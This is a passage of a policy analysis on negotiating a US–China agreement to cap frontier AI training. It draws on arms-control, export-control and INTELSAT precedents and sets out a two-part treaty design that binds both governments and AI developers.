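If Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, *s* might be low once better American models stopped appearing, and an American pause could gain more than six months. If it depends mainly on Chinese engineers and chips, the pause would gain about as much time as the lag, or less if China used the time to build more data centres. The evidence on distillation does not settle which is closer to the truth. It does suggest that American companies could gain time by blocking fraudulent accounts, which they could do without any agreement.

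The estimate of a couple of years for a US–China deal has weaker support. In Epoch AI's data, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored about the same as one Anthropic had released the previous October, though with a wide margin of error. That puts a developer outside both countries well under two years behind. Developers anywhere could also build on the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only three months behind the best public closed model. But a deal that ended the publication of new American and Chinese weights and cut off the supply of chips would slow these developers sharply. A couple of years is plausible if the two powers enforce both measures, but too long if they limit only their own AI development.

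The number of parties a deal needs depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need international coordination. Two governments might secure roughly a year or two between them, but a delay of many years would require the consent or restraint of every country that could catch up in that time.

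### Diffusion during the talks

The number of parties needed could also grow while governments negotiate. Moser and Rose's estimate from trade talks gives a rough idea of how much this might matter.

Suppose talks between two parties have a median length of 24 months, which falls between the medians for the bilateral treaties (about 20 months) and multilateral treaties (about 26 months) compared earlier. If unfinished talks have the same chance of finishing each month, the chance of a deal within *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/24). The chance of a deal within 36 months is then 1 − 2^(−1.5), or about 65%.

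With *n* parties, the monthly rate of reaching a deal is (*n*/2)^(−0.642) times the rate for two parties, which is 0.41 times for eight parties. Eight parties negotiating for 36 months therefore have the same 35% chance of a deal as two parties negotiating for about 15 months.

Now suppose two parties are enough at the start, but the number doubles every 18 months. It reaches four halfway through and eight at the end. At month *t* the rate is multiplied by 2^(−0.642*t*/18), which declines smoothly from 1 to 0.64 at month 18 and 0.41 at month 36. Adding up the multiplier over the 36 months gives

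18 × (1 − 2^(−1.284)) / (0.642 ln 2) ≈ 24 months

of two-party talks. That equals the assumed median, so the chance of a deal is about 50%.

| Necessary parties | Equivalent length of two-party talks | Chance of a deal within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 36 months | 65% |
| 2 at the start, doubling every 18 months | 24 months | 50% |
| 8 throughout | 15 months | 35% |

If governments open talks a year later, when about three parties are already needed and the number keeps doubling, the chance of a deal within 36 months of opening falls from 50% to about 40%. Extra time also helps less than it would with a fixed group. In this model, a fixed group of eight would eventually agree, but if the number of parties kept doubling, the chance of a deal would level off at just under 70%.

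The coefficient comes from regional trade agreements, and there was little sign in the 16 treaties compared earlier that arms control talks took longer with more parties. Even for trade, statistical error alone gives a range of 45% to 55% for the 50% figure and 26% to 46% for the 35% figure. The starting median and the doubling every 18 months are assumptions, since nobody has measured how fast the number of necessary parties grows. The calculation also assumes that every necessary party joins the negotiation, although the two powers could agree on a text first and bring in the others by accession.

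### Whether chips and costs keep the group small

The number of parties needed might never double, because leading developers spend more on training every year and a handful of companies make the chips they need. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers with less computing power cannot run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users. If better algorithms help more at larger scale, these developers would also gain less from each advance.

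At the frontier, the evidence supports this argument. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. On Raschka's measure, the American model Claude Fable 5.2 still led on 3 December 2026, scoring 368 against 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap may grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

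The argument that money and computing power determine who can reach a capability is much weaker when the capability is fixed. It implies that developers with little of either should be years behind, but Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue was only $105 million (CAISI, 2026), had a model that was four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests. According to Epoch AI's data, xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. In July, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that scored higher and had taken about a seventieth as much computation. Alibaba may have had help from distillation, but an agreement to stop a capability from spreading would have to deal with distilled models too.

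The gap between the two countries has not widened steadily as costs have risen. The American lead on Epoch AI's index was 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine that November, according to approximate figures that SCSP read from a chart of the index.

Nearly all the developers close behind the leaders are in the United States or China, so the number of states an agreement needs has grown more slowly than the number of developers. A bilateral agreement could cover Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. To keep the number of states low, however, the two governments would have to stop those companies, and American ones such as Amazon, from publishing the weights of models above the agreed limit. A deal that capped training at a high level but allowed publication would let every country obtain models trained up to the cap.

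Chip controls could delay developers elsewhere, but better algorithms weaken them over time. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s unmonitored. Those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year at half speed, or 1/400 of 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, they could match what 10^26 operations can achieve today after about 3.3 years. At threefold a year, it would take about 5.5 years. If small clusters gained only 9% a year, it would take more than 60 years. An agreement that relied on counting chips might therefore hold for a few years or for decades, depending on how much algorithmic progress works on small clusters and whether a ban on the research could stop it.

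## Third states whose consent or restraint the two powers need

The United States and China could not control the world's AI chips on their own, because the main suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A deal on frontier AI would need cooperation from all three, and other things from other states.

| Role | Examples | What the two powers need | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Control over who buys chips and chipmaking machines | Outsiders can buy the hardware |
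| Potential builder or host | France, United Arab Emirates | Restraint, or inspection of data centres | Frontier training moves there |
| Ally or critic | Japan, EU members, India | Acceptance of the terms | Fewer states join, or they form a rival group |

A country can have more than one role. Japan, for instance, makes chipmaking equipment and is also an ally whose security a US–China deal would affect.

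### Other countries' missiles in the INF talks

Third states complicated the US–Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles from the start. The Soviet Union proposed that each side cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe to 300 by 1990, and it counted British and French weapons on the American side. It estimated that Britain and France had 255, which would have left the United States 45. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, list whether to count British and French weapons as one of four issues that blocked agreement until late in the talks.

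Britain and France refused to take part. PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, explains that the British and French arsenals were well behind the superpowers', so a ceiling might have stopped the two countries from building forces that could survive a first strike. Moscow also wanted them to end their nuclear cooperation with the United States, which Britain in particular relied on.

Gorbachev dropped the demand for compensation in October 1985, 46 months after the first session. It is hard to say how much of that time was due to the demand, because the Soviet Union had walked out in 1983 over the arrival of American missiles in Europe, and PIR Center thinks Moscow probably used the British and French weapons as leverage. A government reluctant to agree can point to a country outside the talks. In AI talks, Beijing could ask for British or French developers to count towards an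 American limit.

Moscow could give way because its long-range missiles were enough to deter Britain, France and China. Bohlen and colleagues call this "strategic insurance". Two governments that stopped training AI would have less of this insurance, since a third country could eventually build better models than theirs. Their nearest equivalent would be the chips they still owned, which would let them resume training if someone else began to overtake them.

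Japan had a different complaint, that a treaty covering only Europe would leave Soviet SS-20 missiles in Asia, where they could reach Japan, China and South Korea. In February 1986, President Reagan wrote to the Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, that he was leaning towards removing the missiles from Europe first and halving those in Asia, according to declassified documents described by Japan Press Weekly (2018). Nakasone raised concerns four days later. In recollections for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Reagan's adviser Edward Rowny says that the president accepted Nakasone's request for a worldwide ban, though Secretary of State George Shultz feared it would put the treaty at risk.

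Shultz's fear proved wrong. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev still wanted to keep 100 warheads in Asia. He gave them up in July 1987, 17 months after Nakasone's letter, and signed the treaty less than five months later. A Japanese official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan welcomes Soviet arms offer* thought Gorbachev needed an agreement to get a summit with Reagan. Moscow was making other concessions at the time, so Japan's demand may have added little delay.

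The INF Treaty needed the consent of the countries that hosted the missiles, because inspectors had to visit bases there. Three days after the signing, the United States and five NATO countries signed an agreement on Soviet inspections, and the Soviet Union soon made a similar one with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. West Germany had already promised to scrap its own Pershing missiles in parallel, which kept them formally outside the treaty.

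The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had two parties but needed formal consent from seven other governments. They gave it quickly, probably because NATO had decided in 1979 that the talks should be bilateral and Washington had consulted its allies throughout. No group of states has asked Washington and Beijing to negotiate about AI on its behalf.

### China and the nuclear treaties it never joined

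The INF Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, while China, Pakistan and others built up missiles of the kinds it banned. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes for the think tank CSBA that Russia's defence minister was complaining about this by 2005, and in 2007 told his American counterpart that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That October, Washington and Moscow jointly called at the United Nations for a worldwide ban, but no other country would join. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that most of these countries regarded the missiles as essential to their security.

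When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he mainly blamed Russian violations. But he also called it unacceptable for the United States to comply while Russia and China built missiles the treaty banned, according to *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018). China unsurprisingly opposed the withdrawal, since the treaty restrained the United States and Russia but not China.

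The treaty had been in force for 17 years when the Russian minister complained in 2005. Outsiders could become a problem much sooner in AI, where the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

China's absence has also held up a successor to New START. In June 2020, American officials set out empty seats with Chinese flags at talks with Russia in Vienna, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. Fu Cong, China's senior arms control official, said in July that China would join only if the United States cut its arsenal to China's size. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads, while the United States had around 6,000.

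By September the Americans were willing to start with Russia alone, as long as China could join later. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shifts Arms Control Strategy with Russia* reports that Russia wanted Britain and France included in any multilateral agreement, which would have raised the number of additional parties from one to three. In CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control*, a group of experts convened by a Washington think tank concluded that American requests such as talks with China had further slowed a negotiation that had started late. All five governments have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

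China's main argument has weakened but not disappeared. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. In October a Chinese spokeswoman still called it unfair to expect China to take part in trilateral nuclear disarmament on equal terms, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026), a Russian-language news report. According to Arms Control Today, Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before the November summit in Shenzhen. That may signal some flexibility, though it could also have been an oversight.

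Countries behind in AI, such as India or France, could reasonably object that equal rules would preserve an unequal position, as China argues about warheads. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing AI applications, but nobody could train a new model above the limit. American and Chinese companies own nearly all the models already above it.

### How long the chip controls took

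The United States has already had to win over the Netherlands and Japan, two of the suppliers that an AI agreement would need. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that the restrictions could have backfired disastrously if Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced American ones.

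| Date | Step | Months since the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States issues its rules | 0 |
| 27 January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding | 4 |
| 9 March 2023 | The Dutch government sets out its plans | 5 |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment take effect | 9 |
| September 2023 | The Dutch controls take effect | 11 |

The first step was about as quick as the Moscow Treaty of 2002, but the talks had begun earlier than the table suggests. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* reports that Washington had been pressing both allies well before October 2022.

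Some officials told CSIS that the governments had reached an "understanding" in January rather than a formal deal, with details still to settle. The governments planned no public announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), and each ally had to write its own rules. The first Dutch details came on 9 March, according to A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China*. Nearly two-thirds of the 11 months came after the three governments had agreed, and Chinese chipmakers could use that time to order machines before the controls applied.

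The understanding has since needed updating. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some shipments of two older ASML machines. The Netherlands brought those machines under Dutch licensing in September 2024, again 11 months later, and widened its controls once more in April 2025. Each time the United States acted first, which it could do partly because its rules apply to some foreign products that use American technology.

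Small groups can therefore move fast, but this was close to the easiest case. The three governments were allies, they restricted sales to a country outside the group, and they accepted no limit on their own AI. They needed no treaty or inspections. For a US–China agreement, suppliers would have to restrict sales to every country outside the agreement and help track each new chip. They would also be helping China enforce a deal after years of American pressure to treat China as the threat.

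Washington and Beijing could reduce the delay by involving suppliers before signing. If they waited, and the new controls again took 11 months, the delay would use up about half of the two years they might gain from a deal.

### What middle powers want and can offer

Middle powers, meaning states with influence but no leading position in AI, mostly want access to the technology. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that fear of losing this access has made them less willing to support strict rules.

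The European Union has the most demanding law, the AI Act, which puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. But Chatham House sees the EU moving away from safety and towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash. Britain's government promised AI regulation, then concentrated on attracting American investment. Both might welcome a US–China agreement that meant they didn't have to regulate frontier AI alone, though neither seems likely to risk its relations with the United States to get one.

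India and many developing countries judge proposals by who gets to use frontier models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. For the Gulf, the article cites a framework from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, that requires closer scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds. Because the framework is company policy, it does not commit the United Arab Emirates to accept limits.

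Middle powers also have assets the two leaders need. Some control parts of the chip industry that neither leader could quickly replace, and Britain has one of the most experienced government testing institutes. Middle powers may be less useful as neutral inspectors. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by supporting independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance.

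Pax Silica is one of two groupings that don't need both leading states to start. Led by the United States, it brings countries together over secure supply chains and economic advantage. Chatham House cites the researcher Anton Leicht's view that such an arrangement might eventually hold together better than one based on shared values. Pax Silica could help Washington secure suppliers' cooperation with a later AI agreement, but it could also make that agreement harder to reach, since Beijing may see the group as an attempt to exclude China.

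The other is a global compact on extreme AI risks, which the think tank Strategic Foresight Group proposed in July 2026. Governments would agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Developers would test the most powerful models for these dangers before release and report serious incidents, perhaps within about 72 hours. The compact is meant to include the United States and China, but other states could adopt most of it first.

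Some national AI frameworks already have similar compute thresholds, without a negotiation. South Korea's rules use about 10^26 training operations as a reference point for high-performance systems, and China's framework has a special tier near the same level. The compact would use a band of 10^26 to 10^27, together with a capability test. Separate national laws with similar thresholds would give negotiators definitions to start from, which could shorten the preparation stage of a later treaty.

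The threshold would miss some capable models, however. The Qwen3 model that outscored Grok 3 took roughly 5 × 10^24 operations to train, a twentieth of the band's lower limit. GCSP notes that governments would have to review the threshold as algorithms improved. The compact would also mainly require testing and reporting, so developers could keep building more powerful models.

A coalition without the United States and China could not limit frontier AI by itself, because the two countries have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. It may contribute most by preparing definitions, tests and a draft text. Chatham House says lasting AI governance may come only after a crisis. If so, this preparation could save the two powers months once they wanted a deal.

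### Whether the two powers could bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every other state into their proposed agreement. They believe that if both governments were very worried about superintelligence, the two could restrain any developers outside the agreement enough to remove the threat.

Middle powers' priorities lend this some support. If India and many others want access to chips and models, the two countries that control most of that access can offer them a great deal. A joint offer would also be harder to refuse than a separate American or Chinese one, because a state that refused it could not turn to the other power instead.

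The nuclear record is less encouraging. In 2007 the United States and Russia tried to recruit other countries to the INF ban and none joined, though the two powers put little effort into the idea afterwards and Washington doubted that one set of rules would suit every region. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had enforcement and rewards behind it, yet its most reluctant members took more than 20 years to join. A US–China agreement would need much faster action from the countries that could catch up within a year or two.

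Third states already have enough hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations. The run would take about 23 days on 100,000 H100s, which make up less than 3% of the computing power outside the United States and China. A developer that wanted to escape an agreement's limits could move its staff to a country with spare chips and electricity. American companies run some of the data centres in these countries, so Washington could control those through its own law, but others belong to governments or local companies.

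Each power might also protect its allies and partners. The United States refused for years to bargain with Moscow over British and French missiles, even though this made a treaty harder to reach. It could be just as reluctant to help China shut down a French AI company, and China might shield a developer in a country it wanted as a partner. Threats against third states will be credible only if both powers are prepared to carry them out against their own allies.

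Resentment among third states would make their consent or restraint harder to secure. Countries that had no say in the rules could call them a way for two rich countries to keep the best models for themselves, much as China once said the test ban protected a nuclear monopoly. They might then refuse inspections or pool their chips. Chatham House reports that China is already strengthening its own multilateral organisations as the United States withdraws from others, so a country unhappy with a future deal could have more than one group to turn to. If the deal broke down, these groups could become competing blocs.

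Giving every state a vote on the text would probably take more time than it saved. The two powers could move faster by consulting the suppliers and likely builders during the negotiations, as Washington did with NATO, and by promising other states access to safe models in the agreement itself. Smaller states could still object, but most of them could not train a frontier model soon, so the two powers could keep negotiating with them after the limits took effect.

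## Whether AI companies can be parties to an international agreement

A limit on frontier AI would mainly restrict about 11 companies, yet none of them could sign the treaty that imposed it, because international law reserves treaties for states and international organisations. But a company can sign a separate document linked to a treaty, or a contract that arbitrators and foreign courts will enforce.

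### Why a company cannot sign a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A second convention, from 1986, covers treaties with international organisations, according to the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Neither convention covers agreements with companies. Article 3 of the 1969 text preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", but lawyers disagree about whether a company can be such a subject.

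The leading case concerned an oil concession that Iran signed in 1933 with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, after the League of Nations had mediated between Iran and Britain. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties and conventions, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

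In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice called the company's concession from Iran "nothing more than a concessionary contract" and declined jurisdiction by nine votes to five. Britain had not signed the concession, so neither Britain nor Iran owed the other anything under it. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro (translation)* noted that the British government owned most of the company's shares, but that did not change the result.

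A contract between China and OpenAI would not bind the United States, which could pass a law that prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise.

### Two linked texts for satellites

Governments and companies have signed linked agreements before. In 1964, a group of mostly Western governments set up INTELSAT, a shared system of communications satellites. Governments signed the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1964), and each either signed a second agreement itself or chose a public or private operator to sign it. The United States chose Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, and the first agreement made Comsat the system's manager.

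The two texts took about four and a half months to negotiate, counting from 6 April, when an American delegation was due in Europe for talks, to 20 August, when both texts opened for signature and took effect. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* stresses that a meeting in Rome that February was not a negotiation. Comsat had tried to put off the talks because it was about to sell shares.

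A permanent version took much longer. The conference opened on 24 February 1969, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969), and finished in May 1971. In *Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*, Nixon congratulated the delegates on 27 months of work. The texts took effect in February 1973, 48 months after the opening. Both durations are close to the medians for the eight multilateral conventions compared earlier. An official interviewed by the COMSAT History Project thought a dispute over American dominance, including Comsat's role, was one reason for the delay.

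The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) contains several rules that an AI agreement could borrow:

- The treaty did not take effect for a country until its government or chosen operator had signed the second text.
- If an operator left, its government had to take its place, choose another or leave too.
- The governing board could suspend an operator that failed to correct a breach within three months of a warning, and the other operators could then expel it.

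Governments had little direct power over each other's operators. Disputes between two governments went to compulsory arbitration, but a dispute between a government and an operator went to arbitration only if both agreed. Domestic law governed the relationship between each operator and its own government.

INTELSAT's satellites passed to a private company in 2001. The remaining treaty body oversees that company partly through contracts, and it complained that the company had given it too little money in recent years, according to Warren Communications News (2025). A body that supervised AI companies would be safer if governments or a compulsory levy funded it.

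### Contracts between a state and a company

A government can also contract directly with a foreign company and agree to arbitrate disputes. This can be quick. For example, Iran and the oil company signed the 1933 concession less than three months after Britain and Iran told the League that the company would negotiate.

Such a contract may have some protection under international law even though it is not a treaty. Libya nationalised the concessions of two American oil companies in 1973 and 1974. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that the contracts gave the companies a limited capacity to enforce their rights under international law, and that Libya could not cancel those rights by changing its own law. He ordered Libya to carry out the contracts. Libya had boycotted the case but later settled by supplying about $152 million of crude oil. In BP's similar case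 against Libya, a different arbitrator refused to order Libya to carry out the contract, so Dupuy's approach is not a settled rule.

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, has offered a standard procedure for arbitrating investment disputes between states and foreign companies since 1966. The state and the company must both consent in writing, and they can choose the governing law. If they choose none, the arbitrators apply the state's law together with international law. More than 150 states, including the United States and China, must treat an ICSID award of money like a final judgment of their own courts.

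The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) would be a poor forum for enforcing a limit on AI. It hears only disputes that arise directly out of an investment, and a promise not to train a model does not seem to be one. Member states are also required to enforce only awards of money, so their courts could refuse to enforce an order to stop a training run.

### The Bangladesh accord and public pledges

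Companies can also make binding agreements with non-state bodies. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. Five days later, brands and unions met in Geneva to discuss a safety agreement. On 23 May, more than 40 companies signed the agreement with two global unions and four Bangladeshi union federations.

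Most of the work came before the 24 days between the meeting and the signing. Unions had been proposing similar terms since a fatal fire in February 2010, according to *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two groups that took part. In 2012, two companies accepted a version that could not start until four large buyers had joined. No others joined until after the collapse.

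Both the companies and the unions could enforce the accord. A steering committee drawn from both sides, with a neutral chair, had 21 days to decide a dispute. The loser could go to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the result in the courts of the company's home country (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II*, 2013). Those courts would apply the New York Convention, a treaty under which states enforce foreign arbitration awards.

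The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that both brands settled before a hearing, and the cases closed in July 2018. The brands paid more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs, according to IndustriALL (2018), one of the unions. The accord has since grown into an international agreement that 300 brands had signed by September 2026, according to the International Accord.

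A company can make a public pledge even faster, as leading AI developers have done, because nobody else has to agree. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public promises to end atmospheric nuclear tests were binding, but that rule applies to states. A company's pledge is enforceable only if domestic law makes it so. In 2025, for example, California passed a law that lets its attorney general seek penalties from a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but China could not bring a case under that law.

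| Form | Who signs | Governing law | Who can enforce it | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked texts (INTELSAT) | States sign one, states or their operators the other | International law between states, domestic law between a state and its operator | Governing bodies and arbitrators | 4.5 months in 1964, 27 for the permanent version |
| State–company contract (Iran, 1933) | A state and a company | Whatever the contract specifies | Either side, through arbitration | Under 3 months |
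| Company–union agreement (Bangladesh) | Companies and unions | Contract and arbitration law | Any signatory, through arbitration and then the courts | 24 days, or 39 months from the first proposals |
| Public pledge | One company | Domestic law, if any applies | Usually a domestic regulator | Days or weeks |

### A two-part agreement for AI

Linked texts suit frontier AI best because they bind both governments and developers. The treaty between the United States and China could be short. The numbers below are only illustrations.

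1. Each state bans training runs above 10^26 operations, including its own.
2. Any developer that plans a run above 10^25 operations needs a licence from its government, and can get one only by signing the developers' agreement.
3. A joint commission employs American and Chinese inspectors and can sign contracts and bring cases.
4. Each state's courts enforce the commission's orders and the arbitrators' awards.
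5. Each state answers to the other for every developer under its jurisdiction.

The first article has to cover governments because the developers' agreement would not cover them. INTELSAT exempted separate satellites that governments used solely for national security. The same exemption for AI would let either government train a forbidden model in a military laboratory.

Each developer would then sign the second text separately with the commission. OpenAI, for example, would promise to give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10^25 operations and to admit inspectors within 48 hours. The inspectors could examine chips, electricity use and training logs, but not the model's weights. OpenAI would also have to pause a run if the commission ordered it to, and leave a deposit to cover penalties. Alibaba would make the same promises.

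| Who | What it owes | To whom | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments | The ban, licences and enforcement | Each other | Arbitration, and the other government may suspend its own limits |
| Developers | Reports, inspections, pauses and penalties | The commission, and their own government through the licence | A halt to the run, loss of the deposit and then of the licence |
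| Owners of rented data centres | Refusing to host unlicensed runs | Their own government | Penalties under domestic law |

OpenAI would have no direct obligations to Beijing, and Alibaba none to Washington, which should make signing easier for both. But each government could use its seat on the commission to protect its own companies. To prevent this, either government should be able to have the commission order a 14-day pause and open a case. If the arbitrators found no good reason for the pause, the government that requested it would compensate the company.

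Arbitration would have to be much faster than in the Bangladesh cases, where the tribunal took almost seven months to form. At the rate METR recently measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would nearly quadruple in that time. The two governments could appoint a standing panel in advance and have the Permanent Court of Arbitration administer it. In July 2018 the Court was handling 57 cases under contracts that involved a state or other public body.

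The treaty also needs its own rule on enforcement. The United States and China belong to the New York Convention but apply it only to commercial disputes, and a court can refuse to enforce an arbitral award that conflicts with public policy. A judge might refuse to enforce an order to halt a training run on either ground.

Penalties must be high enough to make breaking the cap unprofitable and, as in Verdier's model of nuclear cheating, they must rise as detection gets worse. Suppose a forbidden run is worth *G* to a company and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching it. If the company can keep the model after being caught, the penalty must exceed *G*/*p*. If it has to delete the model, the penalty need only exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a run worth $5 billion and a 50% chance of detection, these thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion. If inspectors catch only one run in ten, they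 rise to $50 billion and $45 billion, which few developers could pay.

### If a company refuses or a new one appears

INTELSAT's rule that a treaty takes effect only once the operator has signed would be risky for an AI agreement. If each of 11 developers had a 95% chance of signing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all would sign on time would be 0.95^11, or about 57%. Each developer could also hold out for better terms.

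Under the two-part design, the treaty would take effect without the companies. A developer that refused to sign could not get a licence, so it could not lawfully train a model above 10^25 operations, and its government would still be responsible for it. Similarly, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants whose owners never signed it, and American officials can seek a warrant if an owner refuses entry.

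Governments could impose most of the developers' duties by law alone. But a developer that had signed a contract would find it harder to challenge an inspection in court, and the commission could pursue the developer's assets in other countries. Dupuy's reasoning in *Texaco* might, though, let a developer claim compensation if the governments later lowered the cap. The contract should therefore state that the governments can tighten the limits at any time without paying compensation.

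A new American or Chinese developer would sign the same text before its first large training run. Existing signatories could not keep a competitor out or reopen the terms. A developer in France would be harder to cover, because the French government would first have to join the treaty. Google DeepMind's American parent could sign for it, but inspectors would need British consent to visit its London offices.

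### Unequal accountability

American companies can challenge their government in court and publicly refuse its requests, but Chinese companies have far less freedom to resist the Communist Party. A Chinese company's signature may therefore add little to Beijing's own promise. If Chinese officials secretly told a developer to exceed the cap, the commission would be punishing a company for obeying its government. The *Anglo-Iranian* judgment might even help Beijing argue that it is not responsible for a company's contract.

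The fifth article of the treaty deals with that argument by making each state responsible for its developers, whoever owns them. The Outer Space Treaty has the same rule for private space companies and requires states to authorise and continually supervise them. The commission could also hold developers' deposits in a third country, so that it could collect penalties without relying on a Chinese or American court. None of this would stop a government determined to cheat. The main deterrent would be the other government's ability to suspend its own limits.

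### Public power in private hands

Companies that help run an agreement may gain power over public decisions. Comsat, a private company, began with 61% of the votes on the interim committee of INTELSAT, a system that governments had created. Major decisions usually needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% in total. The other members had only 39%, so Comsat could veto most major decisions.

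AI developers should therefore have no vote on the cap or on who gets a licence. They know more than most officials about how training works, so the commission would still need their advice and could publish it. It should also publish arbitration decisions and name the company involved. In the Bangladesh cases, the tribunal kept both brands' names confidential. That may be acceptable for factory repairs, but the public would have a much stronger interest in knowing which company had trained a forbidden model.

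### Competition law

Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans such agreements in the United States, as does Article 101 of the EU's main treaty in Europe, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law also covers agreements to restrict new technology. If the 11 developers simply promised each other not to train larger models, even for safety reasons, customers or smaller rivals could sue.

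The two-part design reduces this risk because governments set the cap and each developer signs only with the commission. Developers would report planned runs to inspectors, not to each other. In the United States, Congress should include an explicit antitrust exemption in the law that creates the licences. It did something similar in the Defense Production Act, which gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carried out voluntary agreements approved by the government.

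An order from a company's government may not protect it abroad. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, and the companies replied that Chinese law had required them to. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that American judges did not have to accept the Chinese government's account of its own law. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021, 16 years after it began. A treaty that expressly required the cap would give Chinese developers a much clearer defence in American courts.

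The US and Chinese governments cannot exempt the developers from European law, though. The European Commission could investigate the developers if the cap affected customers in Europe, so the two governments would need to settle the matter with the EU before the developers signed.

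## Whether involving AI companies would speed up a deal

Once governments had agreed on a limit for frontier AI, licences and contracts could hold developers to it. Whether developers would help governments reach that agreement depends on what the companies stand to lose. Chemical companies faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when one treaty threatened their products and another would open their factories to inspectors.

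### How chemical companies affected two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed they endangered health. But it disputed the evidence, and in 1980 producers and users formed a lobby group to oppose further American rules.

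Governments opened talks on protecting the ozone layer in January 1982 and signed the Vienna Convention 38 months later, in March 1985. The convention provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Governments began negotiating limits in December 1986 and signed the Montreal Protocol nine and a half months later. Under the protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption by 1999.

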